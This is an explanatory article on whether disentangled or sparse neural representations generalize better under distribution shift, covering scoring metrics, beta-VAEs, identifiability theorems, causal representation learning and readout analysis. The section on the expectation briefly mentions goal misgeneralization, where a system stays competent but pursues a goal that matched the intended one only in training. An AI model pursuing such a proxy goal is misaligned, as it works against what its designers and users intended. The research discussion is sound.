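# Do Disentangled or Sparse Representations Generalize Better Under Distribution Shift?

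## What disentanglement, sparsity and distribution shift mean

A neural network computes a vector of numbers, called a representation, from each input and passes it to later layers or to a separate predictor. A representation is disentangled when each number tracks one property of the world, and sparse when most of the numbers or connections are zero. Many researchers have long expected networks with either kind of representation to cope better with data that differ systematically from the training data. This difference is called a distribution shift, and the new data are called out of distribution, or OOD.

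People who hold this expectation often treat three separate claims as one: that training can produce such structure, that the structure improves behaviour on new data, and that it helps people predict or repair that behaviour. Some of these claims can be true while others are false. For example, a network with this structure may still fail on new inputs, but the structure may make the failure easy to diagnose.

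### A cube in an unfamiliar colour

Suppose a network is trained to report a cube's position from camera images. All the cubes in training are red, and the network is then shown a blue one.

In *On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings*, Dittadi, Träuble and colleagues (2020) built an elaborate version of this set-up, with one million simulated images of a robot finger beside a cube in a bowl-shaped stage. Seven properties determine each image: the angles of the finger's three joints, the cube's two position coordinates, its rotation and its hue. Properties like these, which can change separately and affect the data, are called factors of variation. The seven factors allow about 1.52 billion feasible scenes, and the dataset covers roughly 0.065% of them. The factors are partly correlated, because the finger cannot pass through the cube or the floor.

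The network has two parts. An encoder turns the image into a representation, in this study a vector of 10, 25 or 50 numbers. A readout, usually much smaller, predicts something from the representation, such as the cube's position. Researchers commonly train the encoder first, freeze it, and then train the readout on labelled examples. In symbols, factors $v$ produce an image $x = g(v)$, the encoder computes $z = r(x)$, and the readout predicts from $z$ alone.

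Suppose for simplicity that only position $p$ and hue $h$ vary. An encoder that outputs $(p, h)$ is disentangled, while one that outputs $(p+h,\ p-h)$ is entangled, since both coordinates change whenever either factor does. The entangled code keeps all the information, and half the sum of its coordinates is exactly $p$. But a readout trained only on red cubes may not learn to compute half the sum, because the first coordinate minus a constant works just as well while $h$ is fixed. That rule misplaces every blue cube. With the disentangled code, the obvious rule is to copy the first coordinate, which doesn't depend on hue. Both cases assume that the encoder still computes $p$ and $h$ correctly when the cube is blue.

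### Defining and scoring disentanglement

Researchers have not agreed on one definition of disentanglement. In their survey *Disentangled Representation Learning* (2022), Wang, Chen and colleagues credit the usual intuitive definition to Bengio, Courville and Vincent's *Representation Learning* (2012), in which a single coordinate responds to changes in a single factor and stays relatively constant when the other factors change. They also give a stricter definition from group theory, which describes the world by the transformations it allows, such as moving a cube or changing its hue. Under this definition, a representation is disentangled if it splits into matching parts, each of which responds to one group of transformations and ignores the rest. Wang and colleagues note that both definitions assume the factors are naturally independent. Their counterexample is a pendulum in front of a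 lamp, where the lamp's position and the pendulum's angle together determine where the shadow falls.

*On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (Dittadi, 2023) distinguishes disentanglement, where each coordinate captures at most one factor, from completeness, where at most one coordinate captures each factor. A code that stores the cube's rotation as a sine and a cosine in two coordinates is disentangled but incomplete.

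The two scores that come up most often in experiments differ on exactly this point. The DCI framework, which Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, restate and extend, takes its name from disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. To compute the scores, one trains a probe (a simple predictor, such as a random forest) to recover every factor from the representation, and records how heavily the probe leans on each coordinate for each factor. Let $P_{ik}$ be the share of coordinate $i$'s importance that goes to factor $k$, out of $K$ factors. The coordinate's disentanglement score is

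$$D_i = 1 + \sum_{k=1}^{K} P_{ik}\log_K P_{ik},$$

which is one minus the entropy of those shares. If the probe uses a coordinate for position only, the coordinate scores 1. If the probe uses it equally for position and hue, and those are the only factors, it scores 0; a 90/10 division gives about 0.53. The overall score averages over coordinates and gives more weight to the important ones. Completeness applies the same calculation to each factor's importance across the coordinates, and informativeness is the accuracy of the probe's predictions.

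Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, proposed the mutual information gap, or MIG, which needs no probe. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For each factor one finds the coordinate that shares the most information with it, subtracts the figure for the runner-up, and divides by the factor's entropy:

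$$\mathrm{MIG} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{I(z_{\text{best}};v_k)-I(z_{\text{second}};v_k)}{H(v_k)}.$$

The subtraction penalizes a code that spreads a factor over several coordinates, as the $(p+h,\ p-h)$ encoder does. But as Dittadi points out, the gap strictly measures completeness. *FAVAE* (2019), which introduced a method for sequences, notes that MIG can therefore be large when one coordinate absorbs the information about all the factors. The DCI disentanglement score of such a coordinate would be close to zero. A statement that a model is "highly disentangled" should therefore include the name of the score.

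Both scores also require the true value of every factor, which people rarely have outside simulated or carefully staged images. *Towards a Unified Representation Evaluation Framework Beyond Downstream Tasks* (2025) similarly argues that the strict definition often fits only toy datasets with predefined factors. Correlated factors are another problem. *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (2024) compared disentanglement scores with the accuracy of a random forest trained on 1,000 samples. Several scores tracked accuracy reasonably well when the factors were independent. When the factors depended on one another, sufficiency, a new score proposed in the same paper, was the most reliable guide to accuracy.

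### The beta-VAE

Many of the encoders in this literature come from one family of models, the variational autoencoder (VAE). Its encoder assigns each image a probability distribution over codes, and a second network, the decoder, tries to rebuild the image from a code drawn from that distribution. The beta-VAE adds one adjustable number, $\beta$. Training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid x)}\big[\log p(x\mid z)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

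The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second, the Kullback–Leibler or KL term, measures how far the distribution for this image, $q(z\mid x)$, departs from a fixed reference distribution $p(z)$, usually a standard Gaussian with independent coordinates. Setting $\beta = 1$ gives the ordinary VAE. The code can carry information about a particular image only by departing from the reference, and a larger $\beta$ penalizes that departure more heavily.

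To explain why raising $\beta$ should separate the factors, Chen and colleagues split the KL term, averaged over the dataset, into three parts: the mutual information between image and code; the total correlation, which measures how strongly the coordinates depend on one another; and the distance of each coordinate from its reference. Raising $\beta$ increases the penalty on all three. They attribute the disentangling to the penalty on total correlation, and they designed a variant, the beta-TCVAE, that raises the weight on that part alone.

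The penalty on mutual information can make a model stop encoding a factor of variation. Dittadi saw this in the cube images, where some models trained with $\beta = 4$ stopped encoding the cube's rotation. Turning the cube changes few pixels, so encoding the rotation would have improved reconstruction by less than it added to the penalty. The decoder instead drew a cylinder of the right colour in the right place, which is the cube averaged over all its rotations. A higher $\beta$ also doesn't reliably increase disentanglement, since the effect depends strongly on the dataset.

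### Why informativeness needs its own measurement

Informativeness is how accurately the factors can be predicted from a representation, and it varies separately from disentanglement. A code that loses information about rotation can still keep the remaining factors apart. Eastwood and colleagues illustrate the opposite case with a linear mixture that spreads every factor evenly over all the coordinates. A linear probe can recover the factors perfectly from this mixture, but the mixture's disentanglement score is zero.

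The distinction between disentanglement and informativeness matters for almost every comparison in the field. Suppose someone trains a few hundred encoders and finds that the more disentangled ones support better readouts on blue cubes. If those encoders also record position more accurately, their disentanglement may have contributed nothing. *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a follow-up by much of the same team as the cube study, used frozen encoders to train a simulated robot to reach for an object. It reports a weak correlation between some disentanglement scores and reward under shift, which vanished after adjusting for informativeness.

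*GDLAM* (2026) presents a model that encodes actions for training robots and divides its code into four blocks. The model scores higher on disentanglement than the single-block models it is compared with, and its error rises least out of distribution. The paper interprets this as consistent with the benefit of a factorized code. But the model's code is also the most informative of those compared, so the comparison doesn't show which property limited the rise in error.

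Informativeness depends on how powerful the probe is. A raw image contains all the information about the cube's position, yet a linear probe will extract little of it. Eastwood and colleagues therefore add a separate score, explicitness, which is higher when a probe needs less capacity to reach its best performance. Informativeness also depends on the size of the code. On photographs of objects with seven factors, their autoencoder reached an informativeness of 0.75 with five coordinates, 0.99 with ten, and 1.0 with 500, where explicitness was also highest. A fair test of structure would therefore also hold the size of the code fixed.

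### Four things that can be sparse

"Sparse" means mostly zero, and the word is nearly useless until one says what is mostly zero.

Sparsity may refer to a representation's activations, meaning that only a few of its entries are non-zero for any given input. Bengio and colleagues list this among their general assumptions about the world, reasoning that only a small fraction of the possible factors matter for any one observation. Sparse autoencoders are designed to produce this kind of sparsity by rewriting another model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary.

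It may be the weights. A network with nine tenths of its connections removed has sparse weights, whatever its activations look like.

Sparsity can also mean that a readout uses only a few elements of the representation. Yoshua Bengio's *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) comes close to defining disentanglement this way: a simple transformation, ideally one that depends on only a few elements, should be enough to predict a factor. A new task could then be learned quickly, because training would only have to find the relevant elements.

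Finally, the changes between environments may be sparse. When someone moves the cube and camera to another room, perhaps only the lighting changes. This is a claim about the world, so inspecting the network cannot confirm it. Dittadi connects it to the hypothesis that natural changes usually alter only a few factors at a time, an assumption that some training methods exploit.

Evidence about one of these properties is not evidence about another. A perfectly disentangled code for the cube scene would have seven coordinates. Nearly every image would use all seven, so the activations would be dense, even though a readout for hue would need only one coordinate. A code with one unit for each complete scene would have the sparsest activations possible, with a single non-zero entry, but it would entangle everything, because the unit for "red cube, far left, turned ten degrees" would have nothing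 in common with the unit for the same cube in blue. Pruning a network's weights guarantees neither disentanglement nor sparse activations.

### Kinds of shift

Distribution shift, like sparsity, comes in several kinds. *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) constructs three by controlling which factor values enter the training set. A composition split tests on new combinations of values that each appeared in training. For example, a model trained on red cubes on the left and blue cubes on the right is tested on a blue cube on the left. Handling such combinations correctly is called compositional generalization. An interpolation split leaves gaps inside a factor's training range and tests on the values in those gaps. An extrapolation split tests on values beyond the range, such as cubes larger than any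 in training. In all three, the process that turns factors into images stays the same, and only the mix of factor values changes.

Image corruption is a different kind of shift because blur, noise or artificial snow adds a source of variation that the training data never contained. Even a complete set of coordinates for the original factors doesn't include one for this new source.

A broken spurious correlation is a link between a feature and the target that holds in training but fails elsewhere. Schott and colleagues attribute such links to how the training data are selected. Hearts and squares may come in every size, but if the hearts in the training set are mostly small, size seems to predict shape. Dittadi gives the example of a photo collection that shows mountains only in daylight but cities at all hours. A network trained on it may fail on mountains at night, even though it has seen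 both mountains and night scenes. Such a case is also a new combination of familiar values, but it differs from other new combinations because relying on the wrong cue improved the network's predictions during training.

Shifts outside the laboratory seldom fit these categories. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes synthetic shifts, made by altering existing images, from natural ones, which use unmodified images such as a newly collected test set. Across 204 image classifiers, robustness to synthetic shifts often carried over little or not at all to natural ones. A model's success on noisy images of cubes would therefore be weak evidence that it could handle a different camera in a different building.

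### Unfamiliar to which part?

The blue cube example also doesn't specify whether the colour is missing from only the readout's training data or from the encoder's as well. Dittadi and colleagues call these cases OOD1 and OOD2.

Suppose the encoder is trained on images of red and blue cubes, and the readout is then trained to predict position from red cubes only. Testing the system on blue cubes is OOD1, because the encoder was trained on blue cubes but the readout has never received their representations. Testing it on green cubes is OOD2, because neither part was trained on them. In the actual experiments, the encoder was trained on eight hues. In one OOD1 test, the readout was trained on red alone and tested on the other seven. The OOD2 tests used four hues absent from all training and, separately, photographs of the real robot.

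This distinction affects what disentanglement could achieve. In OOD1, the test images come from the distribution the encoder was trained on, so if its code separates position from hue in training, it still does at test time. In OOD2, the images are unfamiliar to the encoder, and nobody knows in advance whether the separation will hold. Disentanglement scores are measured on familiar images, and Schott and colleagues observe that even the mathematical guarantees for recovering the true factors hold only for the training distribution. Their own splits also withhold the test images from the encoder, a setup they compare to OOD2.

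### Three meanings of "generalizes better"

The simplest measure is accuracy on the shifted data. Another is the drop in accuracy from training conditions to shifted ones. Taori and colleagues argue for a third, effective robustness, which is a model's accuracy on the shifted data minus the accuracy that ordinary models with equal in-distribution accuracy typically reach there. They subtract this baseline because models that do better on familiar images nearly always do better on unfamiliar ones too. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) describes this relation as close to a straight line for many datasets and architectures after a standard rescaling of the accuracies (the logit transformation).

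The measures can give conflicting results. In the invented figures below, three networks predict which half of the stage the cube is in. The accuracies of networks A and B come from a hypothetical pair in Taori and colleagues' paper.

| Network | Familiar colours | New colours | Drop | Typical for equally accurate models | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 75% | 5 points | 70% | +5 points |
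| B | 90% | 76% | 14 points | 78% | −2 points |
| C | 60% | 57% | 3 points | 58% | −1 point |

B has the highest accuracy on new colours and A has the highest effective robustness. C has the smallest drop in accuracy, mainly because its accuracy was low to begin with. B is probably the best choice for deployment, but A is more relevant to whether a training method itself improves robustness.

The same conflict appears in real models. On a test of small changes between video frames, Taori and colleagues found that networks made robust to adversarial examples (images altered slightly to cause errors) had an average effective robustness of 6.7 percentage points. But for one standard architecture, these robust networks were on average 8.5 points less accurate under the shift than the same network without the added robustness. Whether disentangled or sparse models generalize better can therefore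 depend on the measure used.

### The expectation

In the classic statement of this hope, Bengio and colleagues wrote that learning to separate the explanatory sources of the data should yield a representation "significantly more robust to the complex and richly structured variations" found in nature. They reasoned that what a learner finds out about one factor mostly carries over to many settings of the others. They contrasted this with building features that ignore irrelevant variation. A network that discards hue can locate blue cubes but cannot sort cubes by colour, and designers seldom know the next task in advance. They concluded that the most robust approach is to disentangle as many factors as possible while discarding as little information as is practical. This recommendation combines disentanglement with informativeness. It was a conjecture, and they offered no experiment that separated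 the two.

The answer is relevant to goal misgeneralization, in which a system stays competent on new inputs but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. This failure would be easier to prevent if separating the factors led a system to rely on the right one, or easier to catch early if it merely let a person see which one the system relies on.

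## Theory: when the true factors can be learned at all

Disentanglement can help with unfamiliar data only if training produces it. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved that we cannot, in general, find the true factors just by fitting a model that explains many unlabelled images with a few independent hidden factors. A completely entangled set of factors can explain the same images equally well.

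The proof concerns identifiability, which means that the data and the stated assumptions leave only harmless ambiguity about the factors. The usual standard, set out in *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026), is that each learned coordinate must be an invertible function of exactly one true factor, though the coordinates can be in any order. Measuring position in inches instead of centimetres is harmless, and so is listing hue before position. A weaker standard requires only that separate groups of coordinates match separate groups of factors.

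### The impossibility theorem

The theorem assumes at least two factors that are statistically independent, so that their joint density is a product, $p(z)=\prod_i p(z_i)$. It doesn't restrict how the factors produce the data. It concludes that infinitely many invertible functions $f$ leave the distribution of the factors exactly as it was and yet satisfy

$$\frac{\partial f_i(u)}{\partial u_j}\neq 0 \quad\text{for all } i \text{ and } j,$$

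except perhaps on a set of probability zero. A small change in any one true factor therefore changes every coordinate of $f(z)$.

The proof builds such a function in steps. It first replaces each factor by its percentile, which gives independent variables spread evenly between 0 and 1. It then replaces each percentile by the value at that percentile of a standard Gaussian. The factors are now independent standard Gaussians, whose joint density depends only on the distance from the origin, so any rotation leaves it unchanged. The proof rotates them using a matrix $A$ with no zero entries, then undoes the first two steps. If $G$ stands for the two replacements together, then $f(u)=G^{-1}(A\,G(u))$. Since $G$ treats each coordinate separately, only $A$ mixes the factors, and each partial derivative of $f$ is a non-zero entry of $A$ multiplied by non-zero numbers.

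Two factors are enough to see this. Let the cube's position $p$ and hue $h$ be independent standard Gaussians, and rotate them by 45 degrees:

$$a=\frac{p+h}{\sqrt2},\qquad b=\frac{h-p}{\sqrt2}.$$

Both new variables have variance $(1+1)/2=1$, and their covariance is $(1-1)/2=0$. Jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent, so $(a,b)$ has the same distribution as $(p,h)$. If the cube moves by one unit without changing colour, $(p,h)$ changes by $(1,\,0)$, while $(a,b)$ changes by about $(0.71,\,-0.71)$.

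We can't tell from the images which pair is the real one. If $x=g(p,h)$ generates them, then $\tilde g(a,b)=g\big(\tfrac{a-b}{\sqrt2},\tfrac{a+b}{\sqrt2}\big)$ generates the same images with the same probabilities. Apart from scale and sign, $(a,b)$ is the entangled code $(p+h,\ p-h)$ from the blue cube example. The beta-TCVAE's penalty on total correlation doesn't favor either code, because both have independent coordinates and therefore a total correlation of zero.

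Gaussian factors are the easiest case, but the construction also works for other distributions. If position and hue are each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, it maps the point (0.5, 0.5) to itself and (0.84, 0.5) to roughly (0.76, 0.24), so changing position alone again changes both coordinates.

### What the theorem leaves open

The result covers arbitrary generative models, the processes that turn factors into data, and learners with no inductive bias, meaning no built-in preference among explanations that fit equally well. Real images may come from processes with more structure. Locatello and colleagues point out that success then requires a learner that prefers certain solutions and a dataset for which those solutions are the true ones. A network might still represent $(p,h)$ more easily than $(a,b)$, but the theorem implies that this preference would have to come from something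 other than the images. The proof also assumes independent factors, although Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent ones.

Nor does the theorem limit informativeness, since an invertible $f$ loses no information.

### Twelve thousand models

Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models to test whether existing methods have useful inductive biases in practice. They trained six VAE variants, including the beta-VAE and beta-TCVAE, on seven image datasets with known factors, using six regularization strengths and 50 random seeds for each setting. Every model had the same convolutional architecture and a ten-dimensional code. They fixed the design in advance and scored the results with six disentanglement metrics.

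On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and regularization strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. A good run with a bad setting often beat a bad run with a good one. Stronger regularization generally made the coordinates of sampled codes less dependent on one another, as intended. But in most methods it made the coordinates of the mean code more dependent, and the mean code is what people normally pass to a readout.

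Dependence on the seed would matter less if one could recognize a good run without labels, but reconstruction error and other quantities that need no labels were poor guides. The team also chose the settings that had scored highest on one dataset and metric, then compared the resulting model with a randomly chosen one. With the same dataset and metric but a new seed, the model with the chosen settings did at least as well in 80.7% of trials. This fell to 59.3% on a different dataset, and to 54.9% when the metric also changed, which is hardly better than picking at random.

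The study also tested whether disentanglement has practical benefits, using readouts that predict the factors from the code. Higher disentanglement correlated with higher accuracy on versions of dSprites, a dataset of simple flat shapes, and to some degree on one set of three-dimensional scenes, but not on the other datasets. Even where the correlation appeared, some disentanglement scores may partly measure informativeness. The study then tested the old claim that disentangled codes need fewer labelled examples, by dividing a readout's accuracy after 100 examples by its accuracy after 10,000. More disentangled codes did not reliably have a higher ratio.

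This is fairly weak evidence against disentanglement itself. Few of the models were reliably disentangled, and the authors warn that better disentangled models might change the result. The study also didn't test the readouts under distribution shift. The journal version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020), extends the study to over 14,000 models and eight datasets and reaches the same conclusions.

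### Pairs of images that differ in few factors

Suppose the images come in pairs that differ in either the cube's position or its hue, but never both. The two images in a pair then differ in exactly one coordinate of the code $(p,h)$, but in both coordinates of the rotated code $(a,b)$. Requiring that only one coordinate differ therefore excludes the rotation, even if the pairs aren't labeled with the factor that changed.

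Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020) proved a general version in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*. The two images in a pair share some factors, and the other $k$ factors take fresh random values. The factors must be independent and continuous, the process that makes the images must be smooth and invertible with a smooth inverse, and the learner must know $k$. For every factor, there must also be some chance that it is the only one unchanged in both of two randomly chosen pairs. If position and rotation always changed together, for example, comparing pairs could not separate them. Given unlimited data, every model that meets these conditions and reproduces the distribution of pairs recovers the true factors, up to order and an invertible rescaling of each.

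Their algorithm, the Ada-GVAE, does not require $k$ to be known. It encodes both images and measures the KL divergence between the two resulting distributions for each coordinate. Coordinates count as unchanged if their divergence is below the midpoint between the largest and smallest divergences. For those coordinates, the algorithm replaces both distributions with their average, and then it trains on both images with the ordinary beta-VAE objective.

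On five datasets, the Ada-GVAE and a close variant consistently beat the unsupervised methods on disentanglement, and they did better when fewer factors changed within a pair. They also made it easier to choose a model, because models with low reconstruction error on the pairs tended to do well on later tasks. One of those tasks involved a shift like the blue cube's, in which the readout was trained on data with one factor fixed at a single value and tested only on the other values. Disentanglement scores correlated with accuracy under this shift, but so did reconstruction error, which depends on how much information the code keeps. The comparison did not adjust for informativeness.

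The researchers generated these pairs artificially from known factors. Neighbouring video frames are the natural substitute, but several factors may change at once from one frame to the next.

### Labels, time and the shape of the distribution

Statisticians studied the same problem earlier as independent component analysis (ICA), which tries to recover independent sources from their mixtures. When the mixing is linear, the sources can be recovered under mild assumptions, mainly that they are not Gaussian. When the mixing is nonlinear, infinitely many solutions have independent components, a result that *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) traces to a 1999 paper by Hyvärinen and Pajunen.

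The most common remedy, according to *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026), is to observe an auxiliary variable alongside the data, such as a time index, a class label or an experimental condition. The sources must be independent given its value, and their distributions must vary enough with it. For example, suppose the cube moves more than usual in one stretch of video, so that $p$ has variance 4 while $h$ still has variance 1. The covariance of $a$ and $b$ there is $(1-4)/2=-1.5$, so they are no longer independent and the rotated code fails the independence requirement. *Neural operator discovery from heterogeneous trajectories* (2026) summarizes the best-known general result, by Khemakhem and colleagues. If the sources' distribution given the auxiliary variable belongs to a sufficiently rich exponential family (a broad class that includes the Gaussians), the sources are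 identifiable up to a separate transformation of each.

Other proofs restrict the mixing function instead of using an auxiliary variable. *Diverse Influence Component Analysis* (2025) surveys several such restrictions, including the requirement that each source affect only some of the observed variables. Other work relies on many prediction tasks that each depend on few factors.

In *Kinks vs. Smoothness* (September 2026), Manring and Huang show that the true sources can be learned without extra labels or sparsity. They assume that each source's density has a kink, like the sharp peak of the Laplace distribution, and that the mixing function is real analytic, meaning that it equals its own Taylor series near every point. An analytic function cannot create or remove a kink, so any alternative set of sources must have its kinks in the same places as the true ones. The alternative sources can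 therefore differ from the true ones only by reordering, changes of sign and shifts. The construction behind the impossibility theorem doesn't apply here, because turning a Laplace variable into a Gaussian one requires a function that is not analytic at the kink.

In simulations with 15 sources, the average correlation between learned and true sources was 0.965 for Laplace sources and 0.514 for Gaussian ones. But when Manring and Huang cut off the tails of the Laplace distribution, the correlation fell to 0.484, although the theorem still applies. On a bounded range, analytic functions can come arbitrarily close to the non-analytic counterexamples that scramble the sources, so training may produce a function almost identical to one of them. Many factors in images are bounded, including the position of a cube on a stage. Manring and Huang conclude that identifying the sources requires substantive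 knowledge of how the data arose.

### Factors that cause one another

Most of the results so far assume that the factors are independent, which excludes scenes like the one with the lamp, the pendulum and its shadow. Causal representation learning drops this assumption. Its goal is to use raw data to recover both the hidden variables and the graph of which ones cause which.

Schölkopf and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, start from the fact that one can write a joint distribution as a product in many ways, of which one follows the causes:

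$$P(X_1,\dots,X_n)=\prod_i P(X_i\mid \text{direct causes of } X_i).$$

Each term in a causal product describes one mechanism. For example, a set of weather stations may have altitude $A$ and average temperature $T$. Austria and Switzerland have different distributions of altitude, but the physics that makes high places colder is nearly the same in both. So only $P(A)$ changes between the two countries in the causal product $P(A)\,P(T\mid A)$, while both terms generally change in the reversed product $P(T)\,P(A\mid T)$.

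They generalize this into the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, which holds that small changes in a distribution usually alter only a few terms of the causal product. Dittadi connects this sparsity of changes between environments to natural shifts, and the pairs used to train the Ada-GVAE are a small example of it. If the hypothesis holds, it can be used to infer causal direction. *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* (Perry, von Kügelgen and Schölkopf, 2022) scores candidate graphs by how few mechanisms would have to change between environments, and proves that this finds the whole graph with high probability. The method works with observed variables, whereas representation learning has to find the variables as well. The hypothesis is also limited to small changes and allows exceptions even among those. Moving a robot to another building,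 for example, may change its lighting, camera, floor and objects together.

Theorems for hidden variables rely on interventions, which are changes to particular mechanisms. A hard intervention cuts a variable off from its causes, as when someone clamps the pendulum at a fixed angle. A soft intervention only changes how the variable depends on its causes. Many earlier proofs needed hard interventions, interventions on one variable at a time, or knowledge of which variable each intervention affected. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (Ng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) proves a result that needs none of these. It allows almost any smooth, invertible process for turning hidden variables into observations. It recovers the full causal graph, provided that each variable is a function of its causes plus Gaussian noise and that the environments differ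 in enough independent ways. The result requires many environments, with eight needed for just one cause and one effect.

The recovered coordinates may also remain partly entangled. Ng and colleagues identify each variable only up to mixing with those of its direct causes that also directly cause everything the variable causes. In the pendulum scene, with a little noise added to the shadow's position, the coordinates for the lamp and the pendulum would each be unmixed. The shadow's coordinate could still be any mixture of shadow, lamp and pendulum, because the shadow causes nothing.

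*Beyond identifiability* (Lee, Jin and Aragam, 2026) needs far fewer environments but assumes that both the causal relations and the mixing are linear. Each environment may intervene on many variables at once, and these variables can be unknown. For any two variables, some environment must intervene on the first but not the second, and another must intervene on the second but not the first. Nine environments are enough for 100 variables, because there are 126 ways to choose four environments from nine. Each variable can therefore have its own set of four, and no set contains another. If each environment intervened on only one variable, the number of environments needed would grow in proportion to the number of variables. The proof also requires data without interventions and a technical condition on the noise. Unlike most work in the area, the paper gives error bounds for finite samples.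 The result doesn't cover photographs, because they are not linear mixtures of position and hue.

Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) showed how much the assumptions matter in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*. They tested three kinds of method on a real light tunnel with a lamp, two rotating polarizers and a camera, and none consistently recovered the known settings. One method reached a correlation of 0.89 with the true factors on simulated images but only 0.29 on real ones, and they attribute the drop to noise in the real measurements. An ordinary supervised network recovered the settings from the same photographs, so the photographs did contain the necessary information.

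### Guarantees that stop at the training data

Even when all the assumptions hold, these theorems do not distinguish between encoders that agree on every possible training image but differ elsewhere, because they compare models only by the distributions they assign to the training data. For example, suppose the training hues run from 0 to 1, and an encoder outputs $(p,h)$ for those hues but $(p+h-1,\ h)$ for any hue above 1. This encoder is continuous and invertible, and it identifies the factors perfectly on the training distribution. But a readout that copies the first coordinate places every cube with a training hue correctly and misplaces every cube with a hue above 1. Identification therefore guarantees that the encoder recovers the factors under OOD1, but not under OOD2.

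More data from the same range would not reveal the fault. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) observes that for any finite training window, infinitely many processes agree within any chosen tolerance inside the window but differ arbitrarily outside it. *Concept Modulation Models* (Yi, Lu and colleagues, 2026) accordingly treats identifiability and extrapolation as separate problems. In its framework, two models that match under all observed conditions also match under a new one only if the equations relating their hidden variables still hold there. Whether they hold depends on the assumptions made about how conditions act on those variables.

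Under the right assumption, extrapolation may not require disentanglement. *Extrapolation Guarantees for Perturbation Modeling Under the Additive Latent Shift Assumption* (2025) assumes that every perturbation, such as a drug or a gene edit, adds a fixed vector to the hidden code. The data determine that code only up to a rotation, which is the ambiguity in the impossibility theorem. But adding vectors works equally well in rotated coordinates, so the model can still predict the effects of some new combinations of perturbations.

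Without such an assumption, an identified code can fail on images that combine familiar elements in a new way. In *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning*, Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues (2023) consider a model trained on some images with a red square and others with a blue triangle, then shown both together. Even if the decoder would draw the new scene correctly from the right code, nothing in ordinary training makes the encoder produce that code.

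## Theory: when a structured code helps on new data

Even if the encoder produces the right code for every image, familiar or not, a disentangled code may have no advantage over an entangled one. In that case only the readout can make errors, and whether disentanglement helps depends on how the readout learns and what it has to predict.

### Readouts that cannot tell a code from its remix

Let the rows of a matrix $Z$ be the codes of the training images, and let the vector $y$ hold their targets. Training a linear readout by least squares finds the weights $w$ that minimize $\|y-Zw\|^2$. If the training codes vary in every direction, so that $Z$ has full column rank, the only solution is $w=(Z^\top Z)^{-1}Z^\top y$.

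Now remix every code with the same invertible matrix $L$, so that $z$ becomes $z'=Lz$ and $Z$ becomes $ZL^\top$. The new solution is

$$w'=(LZ^\top ZL^\top)^{-1}LZ^\top y=(L^\top)^{-1}w,$$

and its prediction for any image is $w'^\top z'=w^\top L^{-1}Lz=w^\top z$. The two readouts agree on every image, including images unlike anything in training, provided the encoder still applies the same $L$ to them. Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues (2023), in *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity*, prove this invariance for readouts trained without regularization. A linear readout can't undo a nonlinear remix, so the argument doesn't cover codes entangled in that way.

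Ridge regression adds a penalty $\lambda\|w\|^2$, so some remixes of the code change its predictions, but rotations and reflections do not. If $Q$ is a rotation or reflection matrix, the weights $Qw$ on the remixed code give the same predictions as $w$ on the original, and $\|Qw\|=\|w\|$, so every candidate has a counterpart with the same fit and the same penalty. Gradient descent from zero weights has the same property, because each step rotates along with the code. The Gaussian counterexample behind the impossibility theorem is such a rotation, so a ridge readout would do equally well on the true factors and on their scrambled version.

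The blue cube example falls outside the least-squares result, because hue never varies when all the training cubes are red. Many sets of weights then fit perfectly. Gradient descent from zero, or ridge regression with a vanishing penalty, picks the set with the smallest sum of squares. Measure hue so that red is 0, and compare three codes for position $p$ and hue $h$:

| Code | Code of a red cube | Weights learned | Prediction for hue $h$ |
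|---|---|---|---|
| $(p,\ h)$ | $(p,\ 0)$ | $(1,\ 0)$ | $p$ |
| $(p+h,\ p-h)$ | $(p,\ p)$ | $(\tfrac12,\ \tfrac12)$ | $p$ |
| $(p+h,\ h)$ | $(p,\ 0)$ | $(1,\ 0)$ | $p+h$ |

The second and third codes are both entangled, but only the third misplaces blue cubes. The second is a reflected and uniformly stretched copy of the disentangled code, so moving the cube and recolouring it still change the code in perpendicular directions. In the third code, those directions are 45 degrees apart. This kind of readout depends on the angle between the directions, not on whether each factor has its own coordinate.

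### Sparse readouts and sparse tasks

Separate coordinates do matter for a readout with an L1 penalty, $\lambda\sum_i|w_i|$, which tends to set many weights to exactly zero. Statisticians call this method the lasso.

If a target equals the first of 100 independent factors, the correct weights on the unmixed code are a single 1 and ninety-nine zeros. Rotating the code with a matrix whose entries are all $+0.1$ or $-0.1$ changes the correct weights to a hundred entries of size 0.1. Their squares still add up to 1, so the ridge penalty is unchanged, but the L1 penalty, the sum of their absolute values, rises from 1 to 10. With only 25 training examples, infinitely many sets of weights fit the data perfectly, and the L1 penalty favours the correct set much more strongly on the unmixed code. Under standard conditions, the number of examples the lasso needs grows roughly as $s\log m$ when $s$ of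 $m$ coordinates matter, while ordinary least squares needs at least $m$.

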